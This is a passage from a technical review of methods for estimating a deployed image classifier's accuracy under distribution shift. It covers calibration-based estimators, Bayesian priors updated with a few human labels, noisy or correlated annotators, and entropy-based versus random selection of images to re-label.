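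Pouget and colleagues make the same point about calibration and give a case in which it is achievable. If the target data are a subgroup of the source population, such as loan applicants with short credit histories, developers can calibrate the probabilities within every identifiable subgroup beforehand. Otherwise, Pouget and colleagues test for a drop in accuracy, a more modest aim than estimating accuracy. They train a small model on labelled source data to predict whether each of the classifier's predictions is right, using signals such as its top score. They then average the small model's output separately over the source test data and the target data, and test whether the target average is lower by more than a set margin. To allow for miscalibration on the target data, they adjust the margin and recommend continuing quality checks.

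On a benchmark of satellite images labelled by land use, this test caught every drop in accuracy of more than three points. That is encouraging for real images, but the benchmark covers only changes over time and between regions. The test would also fail on the cat example if the classifier were as confident about the new camera's pictures as about the old ones.

### Estimators that use the classifier's confidence

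The proof by Kivimäki and colleagues that average confidence is unbiased relies on the confidences being calibrated on the target data. When they are not, the size of the error follows from the usual measure of miscalibration. Sort the n predictions into groups by confidence, and let nₘ be the size of group m, Aₘ its accuracy and Cₘ its average confidence. Then

error of average confidence = |Σₘ (nₘ/n)(Aₘ − Cₘ)| ≤ Σₘ (nₘ/n)|Aₘ − Cₘ|.

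The right-hand side is the expected calibration error. The estimation error can be smaller than this bound because gaps of opposite sign between confidence and accuracy cancel. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, the calibration error is 10 points but the accuracy estimate of 75% is correct. The same inequality holds for the posterior accuracy estimate, with pₙ(ŷₙ) in place of the confidence.

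Under a shift the gaps often have the same sign. Kivimäki and colleagues tested binary classifiers on synthetic data with covariate shift, and in many cases the estimation error rose almost linearly with the calibration error. They also give confidence intervals for the estimate, treating each prediction as a coin toss with its own probability of being right. These intervals are valid only while the calibration assumption holds, and they do not widen when a shift breaks it.

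Two newer estimators try to correct for miscalibration using the source data. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target predictions above the same threshold. If the source accuracy is 80%, and 80% of source predictions have a confidence above 0.6 but only 65% of target predictions do, the estimate is 65%. Difference of confidences adds various kinds of noise to source images, measures how much the average confidence drops each time, and fits a regression that predicts accuracy from that drop.

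Both methods assume that confidence and correctness will be related on the target data as they were on the source data, or on its noisy copies. Kivimäki and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues found cases where the regression would fail. Earlier studies disagree on whether it helps to recalibrate the classifier on source data first. One found that average confidence did better without recalibration, while another found that recalibration improved nearly every estimator. In Kivimäki and colleagues' tests, average confidence often beat the newer methods, though the ranking varied greatly from case to case. They note that earlier tests used target sets of thousands of images, whereas a monitoring system may need an estimate from a few hundred.

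### Accuracy, calibration and class frequencies

For classifiers with two classes, Moreo proves that estimating accuracy, calibrating the scores and estimating the class frequencies on unlabelled data are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to any one gives perfect solutions to the other two. This shows why it is so hard to avoid the calibration assumption.

An example with 1,000 X-rays shows one direction of the proof. Suppose a perfect accuracy estimator gives an accuracy of 90% on the 400 films the classifier labelled "pneumonia" and 95% on the 600 it labelled "healthy". Then 360 films in the first group and 30 in the second have pneumonia, so the class frequency is 39%. To calibrate the scores, one finds the frequency of pneumonia among the films that share each score. In the opposite direction, averaging the calibrated probabilities that each prediction is right gives the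 accuracy.

The proofs require a solution that works on every subset of the images, such as the films labelled "pneumonia". An estimator can therefore get the overall accuracy right because its errors cancel, without having solved calibration. But a method that reliably estimated accuracy on every subgroup, without labels or assumptions, would also make it possible to work out the class frequencies.

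Moreo's experiments show how much the right assumption matters. To simulate covariate shift, Moreo tested classifiers of film and business reviews on sets of 250 reviews, increasing the share from another source from none to all in 100 steps. The simplest estimate, which assumes that accuracy is the same as on the source data, was off by an average of 5.0 points across the 18 combinations of classifier and data. Average thresholded confidence was off by 3.8 points and difference of confidences by 3.7.

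Those averages combine cases where thresholding helped with cases where it hurt. When a classifier trained on business reviews was tested on film reviews by professional critics, its accuracy dropped sharply, and in one case thresholding reduced the estimation error from 11.3 points to 2.6. When the classifier had been trained on the critics' reviews, accuracy hardly changed, and thresholding did worse than assuming no change in all six combinations.

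To test label shift, Moreo varied the class frequencies in ten tabular data sets. The best method was LEAP, which assumes label shift and solves linear equations for the entries of the classifier's confusion table on the new data. On one data set where the positive class was rare, LEAP cut the error in a logistic regression's estimated accuracy from 32.6 points to 3.1. In the tests with covariate shift, LEAP was no better than assuming no change. Difference of confidences did well under both shifts, but in the label-shift tests its regression was trained on samples with the same kind of shift, and Moreo concedes that this may have given it an advantage. None of these tests used images.

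### Several classifiers and a few labels

A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. The method of Shanmugam and colleagues learns the joint distribution of all the classifiers' scores within each class, so it does not have to assume that errors are independent. If one classifier is a copy of another, their scores always match, so the copy adds no evidence.

Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method uses expectation maximisation, but on scores instead of hard labels. It first gives each unlabelled item a provisional label, drawn at random according to the classifiers' average score. It then estimates each class's score distribution by placing a small smooth bump at every item's scores, weighted by the probability that the item belongs to the class. It uses these distributions to update the probabilities, and repeats the estimate and the update 1,000 times. The labelled items keep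 their true labels throughout.

Shanmugam and colleagues' theoretical analysis of a simplified version helps explain why so few labels can be enough. In that version, the unlabelled items are used to locate the clusters of scores, and labels are needed only to identify which cluster belongs to which class. Locating the clusters takes many items, but they can all be unlabelled. Extra classifiers help if they separate the clusters further, but one that is perfectly correlated with the others only makes the estimation harder.

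Shanmugam and colleagues tried 20, 50 and 100 labelled items alongside the 1,000 unlabelled ones, and repeated each run on 50 random splits of the data. They measured the true accuracy on thousands of further labelled items. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.

| Task | 20 labels alone | 20 labels plus unlabelled items | 100 labels alone | 100 labels plus unlabelled items |
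|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Critical outcome | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Return to emergency department | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Molecules that inhibit a SARS virus | 6.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, the method's errors with 20 labels were 5.6 times smaller than those from labels alone. Its advantage was also large on hospital admission, where the assumption of independence failed badly. With 100 labels its average errors were only 1.6 times smaller, and on the molecules the labels alone did better. The method's error there stayed at about 2.3 points with 20, 50 or 100 labels, which is a sign of bias, probably from score distributions that the model fits poorly.

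Part of the advantage at 20 labels may also come from the design of the comparison. Shanmugam and colleagues made sure that every labelled sample contained at least one item from each class. Only about 2% of patients returned to the emergency department, and the classifiers were right 97.7% of the time largely by predicting that nobody would. Including one returning patient among 20 makes such a classifier look at most 95% accurate. In the simplest case, where the classifier always predicts "no return", I calculate that accuracy estimates from 20 random labels would be off by about 2.9 points on average, not 5.1.

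The evidence also does not cover the image problem. The first version of the study included a nine-class image data set derived from ImageNet, but the later version dropped it. Shanmugam and colleagues concentrated on tasks with at most 50 classes because score distributions become hard to estimate with more, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. Most importantly, the experiments involved no distribution shift. To use the method on a deployed classifier, people would have to label some of the target images, because labels from the source data would bias the estimated score distributions towards those of the source data.

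## How do a few human labels change the estimate for all the other images?

A human label for a target image can affect the accuracy estimate in three ways. It can count as the truth for that image, so the image's term in the accuracy average becomes 1 or 0. It can count as another fallible prediction, weighted by the labeller's confusion matrix. It can also count as evidence of how often the deployed classifier is right on images that nobody has re-labelled. Because people can label only a small share of the images, their labels hardly change a badly wrong estimate unless they also count as evidence about the rest.

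### An example with 200 labels

Suppose a classifier was right on 80% of the source images, but its true accuracy on 10,000 target images is 55%. With no other classifier for comparison, each prediction has a posterior probability of 0.80 of being right, so the accuracy estimate starts at 80%. People then label 200 of the target images, chosen at random, and find that 110 of the classifier's predictions on them are right.

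If each label counts only as the truth for its own image, the estimate becomes

(110 + 9,800 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 79.5%.

Even if all 200 predictions had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped only to 78.4%. People correct 90 of the stored labels, which raises the share of images with a correct label from 55% to 55.9%, but the accuracy estimate is still 24.5 points too high.

The posterior of Träuble and colleagues treats the confusion matrices as known, so labelling some images does not change the estimate for the others. If the classifier's accuracy is fixed at 80%, for example, its mistakes on 200 images carry no information about the other 9,800. But they take the matrices from source data only when no labelled target data are available, so re-labelled images can be used to correct the matrices.

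How much a few human labels narrow the estimate for the other images depends on how the labelled images were chosen. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that when people check only some of a language model's answers, the checked answers alone put only wide limits on its overall accuracy. Here the limits are 1.1%, if every unlabelled prediction is wrong, and 99.1%, if every one is right. Random sampling justifies a much narrower range, because the 200 labelled images are then likely to resemble the rest. Images chosen for their high entropy would not be representative.

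To use the labels as evidence about the other images, we treat the classifier's accuracy as an unknown number with its own probability distribution. The usual choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) covers the values from 0 to 1 and has mean α/(α + β), and α and β act like counts of right and wrong predictions already seen. If k of n randomly chosen predictions prove right, the distribution becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean

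(α + k) / (α + β + n).

With a Beta(80, 20) prior, which is worth 100 labels, the estimate is 190/300 = 63.3%. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, worth 10 labels, it is 118/210 = 56.2%. Both priors have a mean of 80%, but the first takes more new labels to outweigh. These estimates change by at most 0.2 points if we use the known results for the 200 labelled images and apply the updated accuracy only to the other 9,800.

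### How much should the source data count?

If the source test set had 25,000 images and we counted each one as much as a new label, the prior would be Beta(20000, 5000), and the 200 new labels would barely change the estimate. The table compares this prior with weaker ones. The last two columns give the typical error (root mean squared, over many random samples of 200 labels) if the true accuracy is 55%, and if there has been no shift and it is still 80%.

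| Prior | Estimate after 110 of 200 | 95% interval | Typical error, accuracy 55% | Typical error, accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(20000, 5000) | 79.8% | 79.3–80.3% | 24.8 points | 0.02 points |
| Beta(80, 20) | 63.3% | 57.9–68.8% | 8.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Beta(8, 2) | 56.2% | 49.5–62.9% | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |
| none (labels alone) | 55.0% | 48.1–61.9% | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |

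Compared with using the labels alone, the Beta(80, 20) prior reduces the error by about one point when nothing has changed and increases it by about five points when accuracy has collapsed. The Beta(20000, 5000) prior reduces the error by almost three points in the first case and increases it by more than 21 in the second. Strong priors also give misleading intervals. The Beta(80, 20) interval is narrower than the interval from the labels alone, and it excludes the true accuracy. A large source test set measures accuracy on source images precisely, but it does not measure how similar the target images are to them, and the strength of the prior should depend on that similarity.

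How much similarity is enough can be worked out. A prior worth s labels gives a smaller mean squared error than n random labels alone if

(prior mean − a)² < a(1 − a) × (2/s + 1/n),

where a is the true accuracy. With 200 labels, the prior worth 100 helps only if accuracy has dropped by less than about 7 points. The prior worth 10 still helps after a drop of up to about 22 points, although it helps less.

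Statisticians who plan clinical trials have a similar problem when they want to use results from earlier trials. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) explains one of their tools, the power prior, which gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.1 turns counts of 80 and 20 into 8 and 2. But the user has to choose the weight before knowing how large the shift is.

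The robust mixture prior lets the new data set the weight. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) defines it as a weighted average of an informative prior, taken from the old data, and a vague one. The weight of the informative part then changes according to how well each part predicted the new data:

new w = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the new data under the informative and the vague part.

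In the example, suppose the informative part is Beta(80, 20), the vague part is Beta(1, 1), which makes every accuracy equally likely, and w = 0.5. Every count of right predictions from 0 to 200 has a probability of about 0.005 under the vague part, but a count of 110 has a probability of only about 0.000002 under the informative part. The weight of the source data therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.0004, and the estimate is 55.0%. If 160 predictions had been right, the weight would have risen to 0.89 and the estimate would have been 80%.

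This prior works less well for moderate shifts. With 144 right predictions out of 200, or 72%, the weight rises to 0.68 and the estimate is 73.7%, because the labels are not unlikely enough under the source prior to outweigh it. Other versions discount the old data more selectively. For example, one of the four methods reviewed in *From priors to performance* (2026) can treat only some of the earlier patients as comparable with the new ones. For images, this would mean learning from the source images that resemble the target images and giving little weight to the rest.

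The same updating works with several classifiers. In the cat, dog and fox example where classifiers A and B had both dropped to 30%, the estimate for A stayed at 71%. Suppose people label 200 random images and find that each classifier got 60 right. With priors of Beta(8, 2) for A and Beta(7, 3) for B, their estimated accuracies become about 32%. Putting those into the confusion matrices and recomputing every label posterior brings the estimate for A down to 32%. 200 labels are enough here because the shortcut estimates only one number per classifier. With full matrices for 1,000 classes, they would leave nearly all the entries at their source values.

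### A separate accuracy for each predicted class

A shift rarely affects every class equally. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, give each predicted class its own Beta distribution. If g is a predicted class, θ_g is the share of its predictions that are right, and p_g is its share of all predictions, overall accuracy is

a = Σ_g p_g θ_g.

The classifier's predictions on the unlabelled images supply p_g at no cost, so people's labels are needed only for θ_g.

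Suppose 30% of the 10,000 predictions are "cat" and 70% are "dog". The 200 labelled images include 60 "cat" predictions, of which 15 are right, and 140 "dog" predictions, of which 95 are right. Each class has a Beta(1.6, 0.4) prior, which has a mean of 80% and counts as much as two labels. The updated accuracies are 27% for "cat" and 68% for "dog", which gives an overall estimate of 55.7%. A single Beta distribution for all predictions would give a similar estimate, but the breakdown shows that "cat" predictions account for most of the drop from 80%.

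Ji and colleagues set the mean of each class's prior to the classifier's average confidence on the unlabelled images it assigns to that class, and gave every prior the weight of two labels. They compared three procedures. The first, the baseline, labelled random images and used a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The second also labelled random images but used the confidence-based prior. The third used the confidence-based prior and also chose which class to label next. At each step it drew an accuracy for each class from that class's current Beta distribution, calculated which class's estimate would improve most with another label, and labelled a random image from that class. Classes with many images and accuracies near 50% get the most labels.

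They ran each procedure 1,000 times on five data sets. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates for individual classes on the three image data sets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Data set | Labels | Random images, flat prior | Random images, confidence prior | Chosen classes, confidence prior |
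|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | 20 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 100 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the prior. Choosing which classes to label reduced the error further in 11 of the 15 comparisons across the five data sets, usually only slightly. The baseline is also weak with only two labels per class. With a flat prior, a class whose two labelled predictions are both right gets an estimated accuracy of 75%, however good the classifier is.

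These errors are for single classes. Overall accuracy is much easier to estimate, and labelling 200 randomly chosen images gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

Choosing which classes to label from helped much more when the aim was to find the classifier's weakest classes. The procedure again drew a plausible accuracy for every class, then labelled an image from the class with the lowest draw. A class with few labels has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes low and the class gets checked. The table compares the baseline with this procedure, using approximate numbers of labels converted from the shares that Ji and colleagues report. The last two columns are for the ten weakest classes, or the three weakest for SVHN.

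| Data set (test images) | Weakest class, random | Weakest class, chosen | Weakest 10 or 3, random | Weakest 10 or 3, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (10,000) | 8,100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| ImageNet (50,000) | 48,500 | 4,700 | 49,800 | 8,600 |
| SVHN (26,000) | 23,500 | 21,500 | 26,000 | 25,000 |

On ImageNet, the procedure needs about a tenth as many labels as random labelling because it soon stops labelling images from classes that are clearly good. SVHN has only ten classes, with similar accuracies, so the procedure can skip little. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts on which the classifier was 99% accurate, random labelling found the weakest class with about 5,600 labels, while the procedure needed about 8,100. Random labelling needs so many labels partly because Ji and colleagues defined the weakest class by the results on the whole test set. ImageNet has only about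 50 test images per class, so some of the labels went into reproducing chance results in that test set.

None of these experiments involved distribution shift, which Ji and colleagues left for future work. In their supplement, they raised the strength of the priors from 2 to 10 and then 100. Stronger priors based on the wrong assumption that the classifier was calibrated took more labels to overcome, but the search for weak classes was fairly robust to the change.

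Under a shift, even priors worth two labels each can be too strong, because their strengths add up. Suppose the 200 labels in the main example were spread evenly over 100 equally common predicted classes, and every class had a Beta(1.6, 0.4) prior. Together the priors would be worth 200 labels, as many as people had supplied. The overall estimate would be (160 + 110)/400 = 67.5%, which is worse than the 63.3% from a single Beta(80, 20) prior. The user should therefore limit the total strength of the priors, or let the classes share information so that a drop in accuracy in most of them lowers the prior for the others. Ji and colleagues treat the classes as independent and suggest sharing information as an extension.

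The groups can be defined by confidence instead of class. Ji and colleagues sorted images into ten ranges of the classifier's score and estimated the accuracy in each. With 20 labels on CIFAR-100, the average error per range was 23.2 points for the baseline and 11.9 for the procedure that chooses which images to label. Images can also be grouped by label posterior. In the cat, dog and fox example, A's predictions have a posterior of 0.949 where B agrees and 0.585 where it does not. If people labelled 50 random images from the group where A and B agree and found A right on only 35, the estimate for every image in that group would fall from 0.949 to 0.71, with the prior counted as two labels.

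### People who make mistakes

The methods so far assume that every human label is correct. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) drop that assumption in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They multiply the classifier's calibrated probability for each class by the probability, taken from the person's confusion matrix, that the person would give the label they gave if that class were the true one. They then rescale the results to sum to one. Träuble and colleagues use the same update for each new classifier, and both methods assume that the predictions being combined are independent given the true label. On the two data sets they studied, Kerrigan and colleagues found that the remaining dependence between the person's and the classifier's predictions was fairly weak.

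The update needs an estimate of the person's confusion matrix. For each true class, Kerrigan and colleagues used a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and centred it on a matrix with most of the probability on the diagonal. They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from online workers to 10,000 small photographs, and on ImageNet-16H, which has distorted ImageNet pictures in 16 classes. On CIFAR-10H, a person was wrong on 4.6% of images, one of the classifiers on 6.1%, and the two combined on 2.9%. On ImageNet-16H, a person was wrong on 10.0% of images, a classifier on 11.1%, and the two combined on 6.6%. Ten images with known true labels were enough to fit a useful combination.

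A version that used only the classifier's top label gained nothing on CIFAR-10H. With one classifier and one person, the method usually picks the answer of whichever is more reliable, so the classifier's answer rarely changes the result. The scores help because they show which predictions the classifier is confident in. Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted the method without any true labels, by extending Dawid and Skene's algorithm, but this took more human labels. All these results are about improving labels on test images like those used to fit the combination.

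Allowing for human error makes the estimate less accurate when the accuracy assumed for the classifier is out of date. Suppose classifier A labels an image "cat" and a person labels it "dog". The person is right on 95% of images, with mistakes spread evenly over the other two classes. If A's accuracy is still set at its source value of 80%, the probability that A is right comes out at 0.17. If A's real accuracy is 55%, that probability should be 0.06. Over a random sample of labelled images, the outdated value gives an accuracy estimate of 61% for A, even though a person has labelled every image. Setting the accuracy to 55% gives an estimate of 55%.

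The problem gets worse when the classifiers share mistakes. Three identical copies of A that predict "cat" give that label a posterior of 0.996, which drops only to 0.93 if our 95% accurate person says "dog". Updating the classifiers' accuracies and the label posteriors together is therefore important. If people rarely err, taking their labels as the truth is safer.

Errors in human labels also bias the simple count of right predictions. Choi and colleagues work this out in an appendix. Let s be the probability that a person's answer supports the classifier's prediction when the prediction is right, and f the probability that it does so when the prediction is wrong. The share of predictions that people appear to confirm is

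r = s × a + f × (1 − a),

so the true accuracy is a = (r − f)/(s − f). For the 95% accurate person and three classes, s = 0.95 and f = 0.025. At a true accuracy of 55%, people confirm 53.4% of predictions. At 95% they confirm 90.4%, so ordinary human error makes a very good classifier look almost five points worse than it is.

The correction requires s and f, which cannot be determined from one label per image. An observed 53.4% means an accuracy of 53.4% if people never err, 55% if they err on 5% of images, and 62% if they err on 20%. Choi and colleagues conclude that a single noisy label per item is generally not enough to determine accuracy. Determining it requires further assumptions, several labels per item, or a set of items whose true labels experts have settled.

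Having specialists settle those labels adds uncertainty. Suppose they check 111 random images and find 61 right predictions and 50 wrong ones, and we use these to measure s and f. The 200 ordinary labels then contribute a standard error of 3.8 points and the specialists' labels 2.0, for a total of 4.3. More ordinary labels would reduce the 3.8 points but not the 2.0. Choi and colleagues derived these formulas but did not test them with real people, because their experiments used questions with known answers.

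The formula was also tested on AI models used as judges. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers it checked but also 40% of the wrong ones. The formula divides by the gap between those rates, 0.44, which multiplies the sampling error by about 2.3. On this benchmark, no pairing of a judge with another model needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample.

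### Several opinions on the same image

In medicine, the best available answer is often the one most specialists agree on. In *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction*, Showalter, Boyd and colleagues (2023) define the true label as the answer that most of a fixed group of experts would give, and try to predict it after asking only some of them.

The method converts the classifier's scores into imaginary votes. Suppose the classifier gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its scores count as three expert votes. The count starts at 2.4 for cat and 0.3 each for dog and fox. If one expert says "dog", cat leads dog by 2.4 to 1.3. A second vote for dog makes it 2.4 to 2.3, and a third puts dog ahead by 3.3 to 2.4. The system keeps asking experts until the probability that its current answer matches the majority passes a threshold.

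The number of votes the classifier is worth plays the same role as the strength of the Beta prior, but the model learns it from the votes collected so far. Showalter and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 1,200 clean images followed by 1,200 heavily distorted ones, with a budget of about two votes per image. The learned version collected fewer votes on the clean images than a version with fixed settings, and more on the distorted ones. The two versions had nearly the same error rate.

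They also tested how much the classifier's predictions improved on images that nobody voted on. After a period with experts available, the system had to label more CIFAR-10H images alone, using what it had learned about the classifier's reliability on each class. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.3 points for a classifier that was right half the time, and by at most 0.3 points for one that was right 85% of the time. So human labels can improve the labels of other images, but far less than they can improve an accuracy estimate, which moved by more than 20 points in the main example.

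Showalter and colleagues treat experts as interchangeable. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) models each expert separately and lets their opinions be correlated with one another and with the classifier's scores. Experts, like classifiers, can share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they erred independently.

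Their model represents each expert's opinion of an image as hidden class probabilities, and learns from past images how these vary together with the classifier's scores. For a new image, it simulates the missing votes and asks the expert whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about the majority. On chest X-rays read by five radiologists, it needed 2.55 votes per image to predict the majority without error, compared with 3.16 for an adapted version of the method of Showalter and colleagues. Without a classifier, at least three votes are needed to be sure of a majority of five. On images of the colon read by three pathologists, their model needed 1.58 votes and the adapted method 1.82.

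An adapted version of Kerrigan and colleagues' method never reached zero error, even after consulting every expert. It treats the experts' votes as noisy evidence about a separate truth, so it can choose one expert's label over the label the other two agree on. This is a fault if the majority vote defines the truth, but it may help if the majority can be wrong.

Kelly and colleagues measure error only against the majority of the experts, so a system with no errors can still repeat every mistake that most of the experts make. An accuracy estimate based on such labels is an estimate of how often the classifier agrees with that majority.

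### Mistakes that people and classifiers share

If three people each label 95% of images correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 99.3%. But if all three mislabel the same 5% of images, the majority vote is still wrong on 5%. Noisy labels also bias measurements of calibration error, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that using more images, averaging or majority voting does not generally remove this bias.

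The errors that most harm an accuracy estimate are those that people share with the deployed classifier. For example, a blurred film can mislead both. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates this by giving each item a difficulty that affects both people and machines. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced by people and AI together, allows for the possibility that annotators agree because they have the same bias as well as the possibility that the label is right, and it continues to consider both as new judgements arrive.

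When people make the same mistakes as the classifier, their labels can bias the estimate as much as a badly chosen prior. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 55%, and people confirm 95% of its right predictions but also 25% of its wrong ones, because the same features mislead them. They will then confirm 63.5% of its predictions, and labelling all 10,000 images would not lower that figure. A correction that assumes people err independently, with f = 0.025, raises the estimate to 65.9%, even further from the true accuracy.

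If specialists settle the true labels of 111 random images, as before, the shared errors can be measured. Ordinary people will have confirmed about a quarter of the 50 wrong predictions, and with f = 0.25 the correction gives 55%. But with 200 ordinary labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 6.6 points, while the classifier's accuracy on the 111 specialist-checked images alone has a standard error of 4.7 points. In this case it would be better to ignore the ordinary labels and spend the money on a few more specialist ones.

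## Does entropy selection beat random selection, and where does its advantage shrink?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. In a direct test, people would re-label the shifted images with the highest label entropy and, separately, an equal number of random images. The test would then compare the errors of the two resulting estimates of a deployed classifier's accuracy. The closest studies each differ from this in at least one way. Some use newer classifiers instead of people, some measure label quality instead, and most involve no shift. They show that entropy selection improves labels faster than random selection when the re-labelling budget is small. There is less evidence about accuracy estimates, and random selection did as well or better in several tests.

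### People checking labels

Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes (2018), in *Active Testing*, studied the nearest equivalent with human labellers. Their test sets come with cheap, unreliable labels, such as the tags that users give their photos, and people can check only some of them. A checked label counts as the truth. An unchecked one counts as a probability, which the method learns from how often people have had to change labels of that category. One of their measures is precision at K, the share of a system's K top-ranked images that really show the object in question. The estimate is

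(1/K) × (number of checked images that show the object + sum of the probabilities for the unchecked images).

This has the same form as the posterior accuracy estimate. In one example, eight of the ten images a system retrieved for the tag "animal" were correct, a precision of 80%. The estimated precision was 30% when counting only the checked images, 40% when trusting the tags on the unchecked ones, and 63% when using the learned probabilities. When Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of systems, trusting the tags could rank them in the wrong order in 15% of trials, and their method reduced this to 3%.

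Their rules for choosing images differ from the entropy rule, however. One rule picks images that the system scores highly for a tag they lack, because the tag was probably left off by mistake. Their set-up doesn't involve distribution shift either. A later paper also called *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) and *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) both argue that this kind of selective checking introduces substantial bias.

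Other studies with repeated labelling have goals other than estimating a classifier's accuracy. *ActiveLab* (2023) includes entropy and random selection among its baselines, but compares them by the accuracy of a model trained on the resulting labels. *Consensus Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) uses similar mathematics, since it gives each classifier a confusion matrix, as Dawid and Skene did, and collects true labels where they are most informative. But it aims to find the best of several classifiers, which can be clear long before that classifier's accuracy is known.

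### Newer classifiers in place of people

Träuble and colleagues also ran their sequence of 17 classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to ResNeXt-101 (2017), selecting images at random instead of by entropy. AlexNet labels every image, and each later classifier re-labels a fixed share. A 10% share is 2,500 of the 25,000 ImageNet images, or about 1,855 of the 18,547 ObjectNet images.

The clearest comparison uses a rule called Replace, in which the newest classifier's answer always overwrites the stored label. The posterior then affects only which images the next classifier labels, so any difference between the two columns for a data set comes from the selection. The table gives the percentage of stored labels that were right at the end. The last column uses a better posterior, with full confusion matrices and softmax scores.

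| Share of images per classifier | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, entropy | ObjectNet, random | ObjectNet, entropy | ObjectNet, entropy with better posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.3 | 76.1 | 22.1 | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 75.7 | 78.5 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| 30% | 77.4 | 78.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 78.4 | 78.9 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 79.2 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

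With a tenth of the computation, entropy selection achieved 86% of the gain from running every classifier on every ImageNet image, while random selection achieved 65%. On ObjectNet, entropy selection achieved 65% and random selection 59%, and with 30% of the computation entropy selection no longer had an advantage.

These percentages describe the stored labels, which came from newer classifiers rather than people, and don't measure the error of an accuracy estimate. They show that high-entropy images are mislabelled more often than others, which is why re-labelling them helps. Träuble and colleagues also plotted the entropies of right and wrong stored labels on ImageNet, and the images with the highest entropy tended to have wrong labels.

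Entropy selection did better on ObjectNet when the stored label was the most probable one under the posterior. It reached 22.7% at a 10% share, against 19.5% for random selection, and 27.8% at a 30% share, against 25.9%. This may be because a single new prediction does not always outweigh the old ones, and the entropy rule keeps sending the same uncertain images back for re-labelling until the posterior settles.

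On CIFAR-10, where the classifiers were right on 93% to 95% of images, entropy selection under Replace beat complete re-labelling. With 20% of the images re-labelled, entropy selection ended at 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for random selection and 94.7% for running every classifier on all images. A new classifier that runs on all images replaces some correct labels with wrong ones. A human labeller who is wrong on 4.6% of images, like the average person in the CIFAR-10H data, would likewise do more harm than good on images whose stored label is already 99% certain.

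### Why the gain in label accuracy shrinks

Entropy selection's advantage over random selection shrinks as the budget grows. If each of the 16 classifiers draws a fresh random tenth of the images, the probability that no classifier selects a given image is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, and that image keeps the label AlexNet gave it. At a 30% share the probability is 0.3%, so nearly every image gets at least one better label whatever the selection rule.

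Human labelling budgets are much smaller than any in the table. Re-labelling 10% of the images for each of 16 classifiers gives 1.6 new labels per image, while 200 human labels for 10,000 images give 0.02. Entropy selection should have its largest relative advantage at such small budgets, but 200 labels can raise label accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Entropy selection's advantage over random selection shrinks on harder shifts, because random selection also finds many errors when errors are common. Suppose the deployed classifier is the last in the sequence, and people re-label 1,000 of 10,000 images without mistakes. On ImageNet the classifier is wrong on 20.8% of images, so 1,000 random images would contain about 208 errors. A perfect selection rule would find 1,000, almost five times as many. On ObjectNet the classifier is wrong on 68.1% of images, so random selection would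 find about 681 errors, and a perfect rule would find only 1.5 times as many.

Entropy selection also depends on how finely it can rank the images. After AlexNet has labelled all 25,000 images, the diagonal shortcut gives every image with the same predicted class the same posterior, so there are at most 1,000 different entropies. The entropy rule therefore starts by selecting whole predicted classes, in an order determined by the source data. For example, if a single deployed classifier divides 10,000 images evenly among ten predicted classes and people can label 500, all 500 labels would go to the class on which the classifier was least reliable before the shift. People would learn nothing about the other nine classes.

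The last column of the table is evidence that poor ranking explains part of the loss on ObjectNet. Full confusion matrices alone raised entropy selection's result from 23.7% to 25.7% at a 10% share, and from 26.9% to 27.5% at 20%. Adding softmax scores raised the 20% result to 29.3%, more than two points above random selection. The stored labels came from the same classifiers in all these runs, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better images. On ImageNet, the scores added nothing to entropy selection at a 20% share, where the simplest posterior already gave 78.5%.

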